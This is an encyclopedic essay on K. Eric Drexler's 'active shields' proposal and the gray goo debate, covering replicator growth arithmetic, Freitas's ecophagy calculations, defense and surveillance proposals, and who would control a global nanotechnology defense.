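# Active shields and global nanotechnology defense as forerunners of the singleton and the pivotal act

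## What danger was a nanotechnology defense meant to stop?

Active shields are a hypothetical automated defense against hostile machines too small to see. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed them in 1986, in a popular book about building objects molecule by molecule under programmed control, a technology that still does not exist. Drexler reasoned that machines capable of this might also copy themselves, and so could spread like bacteria. Over the next two decades, a small community of engineers, programmers and futurists argued about whether anyone could stop such machines, whether a defense would have to cover the whole planet, and who would control it. Two of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later became known for similar ideas. Bostrom's "singleton" is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A "pivotal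 act", a term from the circle around Yudkowsky, is a single action, usually taken with the help of advanced AI, that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's chance of surviving AI.

### Assemblers and replicators

In *Engines Of Creation*, Drexler divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in large groups; even a 1980s transistor held trillions of them. Molecular technology, which Drexler called "nanotechnology", would handle atoms and molecules individually. That word now also covers coatings, fine particles and much else, so writers who mean the original idea tend to say "molecular manufacturing", which means building products by using programmed mechanical control to place molecules.

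Living cells provided evidence that such machines can exist. Their ribosomes build proteins by following instructions in strands of RNA, much as a machine tool of the 1950s cut metal by following instructions on a punched tape. Biologists had already separated ribosomes into more than fifty molecules, mixed these in test tubes and got working ribosomes back. Drexler wanted engineers to start by designing new proteins, use them as the parts of simple machines, and then use those machines to build better ones from stronger materials. In 1986 even the first step was hard, because nobody could predict how a long protein chain would fold. Drexler answered that engineers only had to design new proteins that fold predictably, which did not require predicting how natural ones fold.

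This path led to the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a technical survey by two nanotechnology researchers, reprints Drexler's description. The assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a device reads a molecular tape whose bumps trigger the arm to move or change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules for fuel and building material, and the arm bonds the building material to the workpiece at the points specified by the tape. The assembler might contain a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts. It would be very versatile, but Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler wrote that assemblers would be unable to build everything that could exist, and that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in Drexler's book only in a section heading.

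To reproduce, an assembler needs materials, energy and instructions, along with machinery that can handle all three. If the instructions are on a tape that describes the assembler, the tape reader, the other machinery and the tape itself, the system becomes a replicator, a machine that makes copies of itself.

### The doubling calculation

Drexler estimated how fast a replicator could copy itself. He put its arms, tape readers, chemical processors and simple computer at less than 150 million atoms in total, then rounded up to a billion to leave a wide margin. He assumed it could place a million atoms per second, because fast enzymes process molecules at nearly that rate and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm should be able to move about fifty million times as often. At that speed, a copy would take 1,000 seconds, or a little under seventeen minutes, which is roughly how long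 a bacterium needs to divide under good conditions.

At 1,000 seconds per round, ten hours is enough time for 36 rounds of copying. If every copy also copies itself, the population doubles each round and reaches 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736, the "68 billion" of many later retellings. The first replicator would produce just 36 machines if its copies stayed idle. If the atoms were all carbon, the 68 billion machines would together weigh only one to two milligrams. But thirty more doublings, which take a little over eight hours, bring the mass past a ton. Drexler continued the series until the replicators outweighed the Earth, less than two days after the first began copying.

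He added that the bottle would run dry long before then. The replicator in the example floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, so it doesn't have to forage or digest anything, and its fuel arrives ready to use. The calculation assumes that the last copy finds feedstock as quickly as the first, that no copy fails, and that nothing attacks them. It also ignores waste heat, which would double every 1,000 seconds along with the population. The figure therefore describes the growth of a well-supplied population. It doesn't show how fast replicators could spread through soil, sea or air, which Robert Freitas tried to calculate in 2000.

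Retellings soon left out the bottle. In October 1987 the home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) repeated the fifteen-minute copying time and the 68 billion replicators, but its replicators fed on "air or mud", and after a couple of days they outweighed the solar system. Drexler had used the bottle to explain why molecular manufacturing could be cheap and quick, but without it the same arithmetic reads as a forecast of the end of the world.

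### Accident, weapon, state

The fear was older than the book. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined self-copying machines that would build cities and raise chickens, and warned that using them unwisely offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Drexler took up the subject in chapter 11 of *Engines*, titled "Engines of Destruction". The chapter describes three dangers, which later writers often treated as one.

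One danger was an accident with self-replicating machines. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, an essay on whether the technology is too dangerous to permit, reprints Drexler's central passage on this danger. Drexler warned that artificial "plants" with leaves no better than solar cells could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". His colleagues called this the gray goo problem. Freitas prefers "global ecophagy", the eating of the global environment, as more accurate.

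Someone might also build a dangerous replicator on purpose. Drexler compared replicators with germ warfare, which programmable germs would make far more practical. He also compared them with nuclear weapons. Devastating the Earth with bombs would take rare isotopes and a lot of hardware, while a replicator could start as one speck of ordinary elements.

The remaining danger came from states and did not require runaway replication. A state that reached assemblers first could multiply its arsenal before its rivals could respond. A state with fully automated industry would also no longer need its people as workers, and Drexler thought that need had been one of the few restraints on the worst governments. He gave this argument at least as much room as gray goo and drew a matching moral, that the world must not let an oppressive state take the lead.

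These dangers call for different remedies. Design rules may be enough to prevent accidents. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing produced such rules in 1999 and 2000, and Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, reprint them. Under these rules, artificial replicators must be unable to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers can ensure this by making a device depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside, and by encrypting its blueprint so that any copying error scrambles the whole. An attacker, however, can leave these safeguards out. The drafters evidently saw this gap, because their general principles exempt "defensive measures by responsible members of the international community" from the restrictions they recommend. A deliberate weapon is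 thus the clearest case for an active defense. The danger of a dominating state complicates that case, because an oppressive government would want to own machinery that could police replicators everywhere.

### A disputed technology and a revised threat

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. In 1996 the Foresight Institute offered $250,000 for a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, and twenty years later no one had claimed the prize, according to *Part I* of the institute's own history. Related fields have advanced a lot. Chemists can fold DNA into designed shapes, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on molecular machines. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy counts DNA origami and carbon nanotubes as nanotechnology, but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because neither allows the programmable manufacture of large structures.

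Whether anyone could build an assembler was bitterly disputed around the turn of the century. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, held that a mechanical arm could not do the work because its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction and would stick to whatever they held. He and Drexler argued it out in print in 2003. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) says that Smalley refuted only the "nanobots" of the popular press and had no persuasive argument against the technical proposals. Drexler also welcomed a 2006 review by the US National Research Council as a fair hearing at last, though the passage he quotes from it is more guarded than his welcome. The committee wrote that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it wanted experiments. The question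 remains largely open.

Drexler's own picture of the technology had meanwhile changed. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), he replaced the swarm of free-floating assemblers with a desktop factory, which the Foresight Institute likens to a microwave oven that takes in pure industrial chemicals and puts out finished products. In 2006 he wrote that there was "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines". He and Chris Phoenix had made the full case in a short journal paper, *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004). In passages that Freitas reproduces, they argued that productive capacity can still grow exponentially, since factories can make more factories, but that the equipment need not move about, live off natural resources or mutate. They acknowledged that somebody could still build a free-living replicator, "with great difficulty and little incentive", and wanted to prohibit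 anything that resembled a dangerous one.

The difficulty is easier to see from a list by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group that Phoenix helped to found, which Freitas also quotes. A gray goo device would have to combine five abilities in one tiny package:

- mobility, to travel through the environment;
- a thin shell that keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and computers to interpret them;
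- metabolism, to break down whatever it finds into simple feedstock;
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into more machinery.

The working parts of a desktop factory have only the last of these, and they stop when someone unplugs the factory. The center concluded that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of gray goo by accident. That is a confident claim about machines nobody has made, and it holds only if developers choose the factory design. Still, the center is right that nobody would combine five demanding pieces of engineering by mistake.

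Both the center and Freitas accepted that someone could combine them deliberately. The center thought that goo had almost no military or commercial value but might be used for blackmail, and it worried about irresponsible hobbyists, like the young people who release computer viruses that others have written. Phoenix and Drexler thought that the whole problem should be considered in the context of military competition and arms control, because ordinary weapons from a nanofactory would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract funding. Drexler estimated that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in a few hours, and physics doesn't restrict those products to laptops and medical devices. By 2004, Drexler had almost dropped the accident from his account of the danger, but he kept the arms race and the dominant state, both of which were already part of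 it in 1986.

### The nanotech circles

Few people argued over these dangers, and many of them knew one another. Their oldest institution was the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson started in California in 1986 to coincide with the book. It ran research conferences from 1989, awarded prizes, and held smaller gatherings for "Senior Associates", members who had pledged five years of support. The program for one such gathering, *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM*, lists Drexler, Peterson and Ralph Merkle alongside the libertarian legal scholar David Friedman and Bill Joy, the computer scientist who that same spring publicly called for researchers to give up the technology.

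Between meetings, discussion took place online, much of it in sci.nanotech, a newsgroup on Usenet, an early internet forum system. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall moderated the group. The institute later made him its president, as it announced in Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President*.

The third venue was a mailing list that the Extropians opened in 1991. They were technological optimists, mostly libertarian, who hoped to overcome aging and other biological limits. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* reproduces their principle of "spontaneous order", which meant support for decentralized and voluntary coordination. People who held that principle were unlikely to welcome a planetary defense under one authority, and their unease showed in much of what they wrote about shields.

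*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the list's notable members, along with the economist Robin Hanson and Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who had written the foreword to *Engines*. The roster comes from Wikipedia, and membership is weak evidence of who influenced whom. Some contacts are better documented. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, posted in September 1999, Yudkowsky asked the list how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute had found their founders, money and volunteers, and hinted that he might want to set up something similar. When the Foresight Institute opened its blog the following May, the first post announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that could understand and rewrite its own source code.

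## What were Drexler's active shields, and who would control them?

In the glossary of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler defines an active shield as a defensive system with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its offensive use. The definition doesn't mention nanotechnology or specify an owner or a territory, and Drexler applied the term to missile defenses in orbit as well as to machines that hunt replicators. A system counts as an active shield if its builders have designed it to deny themselves some of the power its weapons would otherwise give them. Drexler described the machinery in chapter 11 and the politics in chapter 12, "Strategies and Survival". Both chapters are needed to understand who would control the shields, because chapter 11 allows their builders much more freedom than the definition suggests.

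### The case against stopping

Chapter 12 begins with the alternative of halting the research. Drexler argued that if individual researchers refused to do dangerous work, others would carry on. He thought it would be worse than useless for voters to ban the work in their own country. A protest movement can stop research only where the public has some power, so its greatest possible success would hand the lead to a more repressive state.

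He contrasted this with nuclear disarmament. A country without nuclear weapons can still hope to resist an occupier, since bombs can destroy people but not govern them. But neither guerrillas nor a whole nation practicing Gandhi's methods could hold out against a state whose automated industry did not need people.

A worldwide treaty banning the research would give no one the lead if everyone obeyed it, but Drexler doubted that inspectors could tell whether everyone did. Instruments can detect nuclear tests from far away, while molecular and AI research can go on in small, ordinary-looking laboratories. To impose a ban by force, an alliance would have to subdue every technically capable state, including those with nuclear weapons. So Drexler gave up on stopping the research and asked who would develop the technology first and what they should do with their lead.

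The argument works best against a partial ban. It is much weaker against delay, and Drexler's own plan needs a good deal of delay.

### What the leader could do

Drexler's "leading force" is the group that reaches the decisive technology first and can shape what follows. Drexler expected this group to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage because assemblers could quickly multiply its arsenal.

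Such a leader could conquer its rivals, but Drexler wanted it to build a defense instead, mainly because of the arms race. Weapons for defense have usually been good for attack as well, so when one country prepares to defend itself, its neighbors take fright and arm themselves. A defense that protected both sides and threatened neither could weaken that cycle. His preference also fits his fear of the dominant state, since a democracy that conquered its rivals would own the same machinery he did not want a dictatorship to have.

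Yet one step in chapter 11 is hard to reconcile with this restraint. If the outcome of an arms race looked doubtful, Drexler wrote, the leading force would probably use its strength to make sure that no opponent caught up. He presented this more as a prediction than as advice, but his engineering case relies on it. Once the leader has shut out its rivals, a shield no longer has to withstand an attack backed by half a continent. It can stay small and defensive, something like a police force, because it faces only what attackers can gather in secret inside the protected territory.

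### Machines against machines

To defend against replicators, Drexler imagined nanomachines that would act somewhat like white blood cells, finding and destroying dangerous self-copying machines. He called such a shield "active" to distinguish it from a fixed wall.

Drexler had no blueprint for active shields, because nobody knew what they would have to fight, but he proposed a way to find one. Engineers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design programs would compete inside sealed laboratories, some building attackers and others building defenses, limited only by the laws of nature and the laboratory walls. The promising defenses would then go through trials in Earthlike environments in space. This amounts to running both sides of an arms race in miniature to learn the minimum a defense needs to win reliably.

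Drexler expected defenders to win for fairly traditional reasons. They fight on familiar ground, with prepared positions and with stockpiles and allies nearby. Replicators would multiply the stockpiles, since a defender could fill its territory with hardware at little cost. AI would speed up design. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a leading force that ran them for one year would have the equivalent of a million years of engineering. Drexler hoped this would be enough to explore the limits of what physics allows and to build a shield against every possible threat.

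The multiplication is correct, but the argument based on it has two weak points. Thinking a million times faster doesn't make experiments run a million times faster, although tests on very small machines could be quick, and many could run at once. More seriously, a rival could use the same systems. Running them for a single day would produce about 2,700 years of engineering, which may be enough to find one hole in a shield. The defender keeps its advantage only while others lack comparable AI and assemblers, so the defense depends on the leader's political power to keep them from catching up.

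### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

Drexler did not expect shields to be ready when the first assemblers arrived. For the interval he proposed two safeguards.

One was the sealed assembler laboratory, a work space that lets information in and out but lets no assembler or product escape. The example in chapter 11 is the size of a thumb and plugs into a computer. Its central chamber, no wider than a human hair, is surrounded by layers of sensors, a charge of metal and oxidizer, and a strong shell of diamond composite. If anything pierces the sensors, from inside or outside, the charge ignites and destroys the contents, and the shell contains the blast.

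Drexler returned to the idea in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book written with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. Its chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains why such a tiny laboratory could be both useful and secure. A cube one thousandth of a millimeter on a side can hold millions of molecular components. For a device of that size, a wall one centimeter thick is like a wall several kilometers thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity is enough to incinerate the device. A researcher in Texas could use a network to run experiments in a laboratory in Maine. The laboratory would have to keep its customers' work secret and assure the authorities that only information left the building.

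The other safeguard was the limited assembler, which had built-in restrictions on what it could make. It might build only one product or a range of approved products, and in the 1991 version it could not copy itself. Once a new device had passed inspection, anyone could have it cheaply.

Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers aren't much use without each other. A sealed laboratory lets information out, which could include the design of a dangerous replicator. That design stays harmless only as long as nobody outside has an assembler that will build whatever its owner asks for. Someone must therefore keep hold of the unrestricted assemblers and make the limited ones so that users can't remove the limits. Whoever does this has a good deal of control over what everyone else may build, long before any shield exists.

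### The comparison with missile defense

In 1986 the word "shield" would have made most American readers think of missiles. Michaud (1986) describes how the debate over missile defense began in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of the American space movement. A 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet anti-missile defenses, which left each country exposed to the other's retaliation, and many Americans disliked this arrangement. In March 1982 a conservative project called High Frontier proposed a layered defense that would start with 432 satellites armed to destroy missiles by hitting them. A year later President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the press named the plan "Star Wars".

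Drexler had seen this quarrel firsthand as an active member of the L-5 Society, a club for people who wanted to settle space. Michaud found no group more divided over space weapons. Some members saw missile defense as a way to get the military to pay for their settlements, while others wanted to keep war out of space.

Drexler objected that a system able to shoot down missiles could also shoot down an opponent's defenses, or blockade space so that the opponent could never build any. *SDI, a Two-Edged Sword*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times article, raised similar worries. It gave the example of a rocket weighing about 450 pounds that could drive an 11-pound interceptor fast enough to catch a missile. With slight changes, the same rocket could send a payload of 200 pounds or more down from orbit, accurately enough to strike an aircraft or a radar antenna.

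Drexler proposed building the restraint into the machine. Satellites could sense a launch, assess it, and fire only if they detected a massive flight of missiles. Such a system would be useless for attacking single satellites or enforcing a blockade. Its builders could also make it unable to tell the two sides apart, and no general would give it daily orders. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which gives both neighbors some protection and threatens neither.

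Others hoped to solve the same problem by changing who controlled the defenses. Michaud records that Richard Ullman, a Princeton professor, suggested giving the United Nations authority over space-based defenses. Kenneth Largman founded an organization to promote coordinated American and Soviet systems, with inspection teams and controlled deployment. The sociologist William Bainbridge proposed an international "Space Patrol" that would shoot down anything that rose above the atmosphere without special permission. Ullman's idea depends on a trustworthy institution. Bainbridge's patrol would be the kind of blockade that Drexler wanted to make impossible, though under international control.

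Drexler's version relies less on trust in an institution and more on trust in a design, so outsiders have to be able to check the design. He and his co-authors gave their clearest answer to how this could be done in 1991, when they recommended "intimate mutual inspection in the form of joint research programs". Engineers who build a system together learn what it can do, which is more convincing than a visit by inspectors to a finished satellite. But to check a molecular machine, the inspectors would need instruments and knowledge close to the builder's own, and the builder would give away part of its lead by sharing them. The inspectors would also have to return after every change to the software.

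The comparison is also hard to extend to replicators. Drexler's satellites are harmless because they fire only at a massive attack. A shield against replicators can't wait for one, because at the copying speed Drexler assumed, one machine becomes more than a thousand in under three hours. It must be allowed to destroy tiny things that have done no damage yet, and that permission is much easier to abuse than an order to fire at a thousand missiles.

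### Testing the definition

Drexler allowed for some early action, writing that shields need not sit idle while dangerous weapons pile up. A shield that destroyed a rival's laboratory before the laboratory had built anything would go further. It would be acting on its owner's suspicion, which the built-in constraints should prevent. The builders might avoid this problem with a general rule that the shield destroys every unlicensed assembler laboratory, including the owner's. The shield would then treat everyone alike, but whoever issued the licenses would hold the real power. Without such a rule, the strike would be the sort of act Drexler expected from the leading force, and the weapon would not be defensive even if it were called a shield.

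A shield that inspects private property satisfies Drexler's 1986 definition, since looking into someone's cellar isn't an offensive use of a weapon in any ordinary sense. His own scenario makes such searches routine, because the remaining threats are those that people prepare in secret inside the protected territory. By 1991 he and his co-authors saw the danger, noting that cheap manufacturing would also make surveillance equipment cheap and that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched". Designers could make machines that destroyed replicators and reported nothing else, but the 1986 definition doesn't require this, so a system could meet it in full and still be an excellent tool for a police state.

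If the owner can change a shield's rules, its constraints are only a policy, which the next government may replace. Many plausible shields therefore lack built-in constraints, because engineers who can repair the software can also redirect it. Freezing the rules would be safer for the neighbors but dangerous for everyone if an attacker found a weapon that the designers had missed. Drexler's plan for an open-ended contest between attackers and defenses suggests that he expected surprises. A reasonable compromise would require several independent parties to approve each change. Those parties, rather than the machine's constraints, would then be the real protection against abuse.

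### One controller, several, or an alliance?

Drexler wanted the democracies to build active shields together. In chapter 12 he observed that they had led most fields of science and technology for decades, and he treated them collectively as the leading force. He thought they should keep that lead, use sealed laboratories and limited assemblers to gain time, and use the time to develop shields. He recommended staying ahead of hostile states while posing as little threat to them as possible, and cooperating with them where that could be done safely. The alliance was supposed to be stronger than everyone outside it, so he was not proposing a balance among equals, though he was not proposing a world government or a single machine in charge of the planet either.

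Readers still disagreed about this in 2001. In *Active Shields/Paradox/Drexler on AI Shields*, part of an online discussion, John Marlow (2001) took chapter 11 to describe AI-controlled shields with weapons superior to all others, reasoning that inferior weapons would make the idea useless. He admitted he was thinking of one global AI but had not attributed that to Drexler. A respondent pointed out that Drexler wrote "AI systems" in the plural, and questioned whether Drexler's "million-year lead in technology" was a lead over the shield's targets. The respondent added that a machine that is just smart enough might be safer than one that is too smart.

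Marlow has the better reading on superiority. Drexler wrote of giving the defending force "overwhelming strength", which requires its attackers to be weaker. But the plural proves little about control, because the number of AI systems does not determine how many governments control them. The book supports an alliance with several members that acts as one power only on the question of who may have unrestricted assemblers. Drexler's definition of a shield cannot settle how the members would resolve a disagreement on that question.

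### What changed in 1991

*Unbounding the Future* moved the shield from the center of the plan to its end. Drexler and his coauthors now considered runaway accidents easy to avoid, because people had no good reason to build a replicator that could live off the land, any more than they had to build a car that forages for fuel in the forest. They thought abuse was the greater danger, and their answer to whether the world could keep the peace was only "an apprehensive maybe".

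For the coming decades, their plan relied on regulation, arms control and measures against terrorism. They wanted rules that made dangerous work very difficult but were loose enough that honest researchers had no reason to break them. James C. Bennett, an entrepreneur and policy commentator whom they quoted, wanted controls on the power-hungry without "an overbearing international regime". They expected that someone would eventually get around the controls and build new weapons, and that by then the world would need "protective systems".

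These systems have more peaceful origins than the shields of 1986. The authors expected engineers to adapt them from "ecosystem protectors", machines that look after the natural environment, and from immune machines developed for medicine. They thought this might take several decades of responsible development, or a few years with help from smart machines. They called this work by far the greatest challenge in the book, and said that the main purpose of regulation was to allow time for it. The plan is more cautious than the one in *Engines* and spreads the early work among doctors, companies and environmental agencies, but it also depends on regulators preventing the worst abuses for much longer.

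The idea of a leading force reappears in milder form in the following chapter, which the Foresight Institute also hosts. In the most hopeful of the chapter's four scenarios, researchers publish their results, so it hardly matters which group builds the first assembler. The industrial democracies together hold "the decisive lead". They trade freely among themselves, inspect one another by working together, and block the flow of critical technology to the remaining dictatorships. Secret military programs exist but fall behind because secrecy slows the people in them.

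In a darker scenario, the same countries have the same technology but don't trust each other. Japan builds the first assembler and keeps its methods secret, and Europe and the United States follow with secret programs. No great power is especially hostile, but military planners running war games keep finding ways the leading country could safely strike first. They look for a shield without success: "Defenses seem possible in principle, but not in time."

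## Could a shield detect and stop replicators in time?

A shield has to find replicators and destroy them while they are still few, so its chances depend on how fast they can spread. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000) was the first systematic attempt to calculate that speed. "Biovorous" means feeding on living matter. Freitas had been writing about defenses for some years. In August 1997, Forrest Bishop told the Extropians' mailing list that Freitas had posted essays called "Police Nanites" to sci.nanotech a few months earlier. Bostrom replied that he couldn't find the essay or Freitas.

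### Distance, ingredients and heat

Freitas first calculated how fast replicators could multiply if nothing slowed them. He estimated that the simplest replicator able to digest living matter would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds, a tenth of the time Drexler had assumed. If food were always within reach, the descendants of one such machine could use up the carbon in every living thing in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. He then looked for what would slow this growth.

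Distance is a weak limit on how fast replicators could spread, because an attacker could release them in many places at once. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 meters per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single site, but only forty minutes from a million evenly spaced sites.

Scarce ingredients could limit how fast replicators copy themselves. Living things are about 23 percent carbon by weight and contain chemical fuel, which makes them a much better source of raw material than rock. But the molecular machine parts that engineers had designed by 2000 also contained sulfur, which is rare both in living things and in the ground. Waiting for enough sulfur could make copying up to 41 times slower. A designer could reduce such delays by choosing different ingredients.

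Waste heat is much harder to design away. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building a kilogram of product by straightforward methods would release about 100 megajoules. He then considered the final doubling, when the replicators are most numerous, and asked how quickly it could happen without pushing the Earth's surface above a chosen temperature. The shortest time is

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *S*)

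Here *E* is the heat released in that doubling, about 5 × 10²³ joules at 100 megajoules per kilogram, and *S* is the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The other term is the power that a planet of radius *R* radiates at temperature *T*; ε measures how well its surface radiates, and σ is a physical constant. The difference between the two terms is the extra heat the planet can shed each second. The results, converted from seconds and kelvins, are these:

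| Mean surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The model ignores greenhouse gases, so it puts the undisturbed Earth at only 8°C. The oceans could in principle absorb all this energy and hardly warm, but Freitas pointed out that replicators feeding on leaves would be surrounded by leaves and still air, which conduct heat poorly.

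His best-known figure comes from the top left of the table. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, replicators would need about 20 months to consume the living world if they kept the warming to about 4°C, which he took as roughly the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists. But by his own formulas, 20 months is the length of the last doubling alone. He put the whole heat-limited stage at about twice as long, so the slow case should take more than three years.

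Faster replicators are easier to detect because they release the same heat in less time. Heat also limits their growth, since water boils at 100°C, including the water in living things, and at higher temperatures the replicators' food burns. Early growth can still be very fast. If the temperature were held to 27°C, the population could double every 100 seconds until it weighed 50 million tonnes, which is only a hundred-thousandth of all living matter. The last 17 doublings, which would consume the rest, would take about seven months.

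### How efficient would an attacker be?

The programmer Hal Finney replied on the Extropians' list within weeks, in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney 2000). He thanked Freitas for the hard numbers but criticized the slow case, which assumes an attacker who hopes to consume the whole biosphere unnoticed. Finney thought people would notice the loss of New York before they noticed four degrees of warming.

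His more serious objection was to the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler's estimate was for systems whose designers had not tried to save energy, whereas an attacker who wanted to hide would try very hard to save it. By Freitas's own figure, plants need only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed drafts of the paper, replied that molecular machines must work slowly, in small, nearly reversible steps, to avoid wasting much energy. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast, and he expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve. His argument is a good reason to distrust the last column of the table, but it is weaker against Finney's figure of 10 megajoules, which doesn't require nearly reversible chemistry.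 The months of warning therefore depend on an engineering estimate that a capable attacker might beat.

### Dust, plankton and lichens

Replicators could also grow outside living things and invade later. Freitas worked through three such cases, including "gray plankton" and "gray lichens". Gray plankton would feed on methane and carbon dioxide at the bottom of the sea. Instruments could detect their heat once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes in total, when they had used less than a billionth of the available carbon. Gray lichens would build themselves from rock using sunlight, and would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of life on Earth. Inspectors could find them by sampling the soil.

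"Gray dust" leaves much less time. It would float in the air, taking its carbon from carbon dioxide and its energy from the Sun. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, it could block one percent of sunlight in 1.85 days and all of it in 2.0 days. If the alarm came at one percent, defenders would have three and a half hours. As a defense, Freitas proposed a net of carbon fibers a nanometer thick, carried by robots that could not copy themselves. A million launch sites, about one per town, would each send up 88 kilograms of robots, which would sweep the atmosphere in about 24 hours.

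The sweep takes longer than the time left after the warning. Freitas answered that once the dust covers the sky, the replicators in it shade one another and their numbers stop growing exponentially, so the defenders can catch up. He also suggested that better dust monitors could raise the alarm much earlier, and that other filters could clean the air in about fifteen minutes.

Yudkowsky found a gap in the dust calculation. Freitas had assumed that a single chemical bond broken by ultraviolet light would disable a machine, so each one needed a thick graphite sunshade, which made it larger and slower to copy. That assumption is cautious when the aim is to prove that such machines can work, but it could understate how fast they can breed. On Freitas's figures, even a machine with no sunshade would copy itself less than five times faster, though that would still shrink the three and a half hours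 to about 45 minutes.

### What has to cover the whole world

Freitas recommended several measures:

- an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves on their own, with simulations and safer designs still allowed;
- continuous infrared observation of the Earth's surface by satellites, to find unexplained hot spots;
- long-term research on countermeasures, including simulated attacks, ways to tell friendly machines from hostile ones, and eventually defensive robots;
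- worldwide monitoring on site, which would track atmospheric gases and sample land, sea and air for nanorobots as the technology advanced.

A few laboratories could do the research, but every capable country would need to agree to the moratorium, and the satellites and sampling would need to cover the whole planet. The satellites would be relatively cheap because they could extend systems that governments already used to study the climate.

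Stopping a deliberate attack requires much closer surveillance. Freitas expected an attacker to build up a hidden population and then switch it from copying to destruction. During the first stage, defenders have three advantages: they can prepare large stocks, they don't have to copy themselves while fighting, and breaking a complex machine takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction starts, only the stocks remain fully useful, so the defense should catch the attackers early. Freitas calculated that about 10²¹ robots, each a micron in size, could visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year and spend 100 seconds in each. They would fill about 1,000 cubic meters and use 10 gigawatts, roughly a thousandth of the power humanity then generated.

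Finney thought this gave the defenders far better technology than the attackers. The defenders could enter and inspect every cell on the planet, while the attackers could not even match the efficiency of a green plant. He wrote that gray goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" by the time anyone had built such a defense. Bradbury replied that the defense could grow in stages, starting with existing heat and gas sensors. He added that critics had to explain how attackers could hide from defenders with equally good technology.

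Another member of the list, Eugene Leitl, explained that well-designed replicators would first disperse inconspicuously, so there would be no hot spots, and that satellites can't see through everything anyway. Defenders would need sensors, stockpiles and transport throughout the landscape, all of which would take much longer to develop and debug than "a fairly stupid brute-force autoreplicator". Bradbury then conceded that he had mainly meant the satellites to look for accidental releases, which start at one point. That is a large concession, because Drexler and his colleagues came to consider an accident the least likely danger.

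Yudkowsky doubted that even machines on the spot would be enough. He argued that if sentries can detect replicators, replicators can also detect sentries and hide. He compared Freitas's analysis to studying a computer's transistors, finding that it almost never accepts a wrong password, and concluding that the Internet is secure. Bradbury answered that machines of this size would probably detect each other by touch, and therefore simultaneously. The sentry could then call for help, while the intruder might have none nearby, and an intruder trying to escape has less time to copy itself. This works against a few intruders in a well-guarded place, as an immune system does against a few bacteria, but not if the sentry mistakes the intruder for a friendly machine.

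### Kurzweil's ninety minutes

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil described a two-phase attack that combines stealth with speed. Replicators first spend several weeks spreading through the living world, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. Then they all multiply where they are. Kurzweil calculated that each could produce a thousand trillion copies in about fifty doublings, or ninety minutes.

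The arithmetic is right. Fifty doublings give 2⁵⁰, or about 1,126 trillion, and ninety minutes allows 108 seconds per doubling, close to Freitas's minimum. At Drexler's original 1,000 seconds, the second phase would take almost fourteen hours. The seeds would be extremely hard to notice, because together they would contain little more than a kilogram of carbon, based on Freitas's estimate of the carbon in living things.

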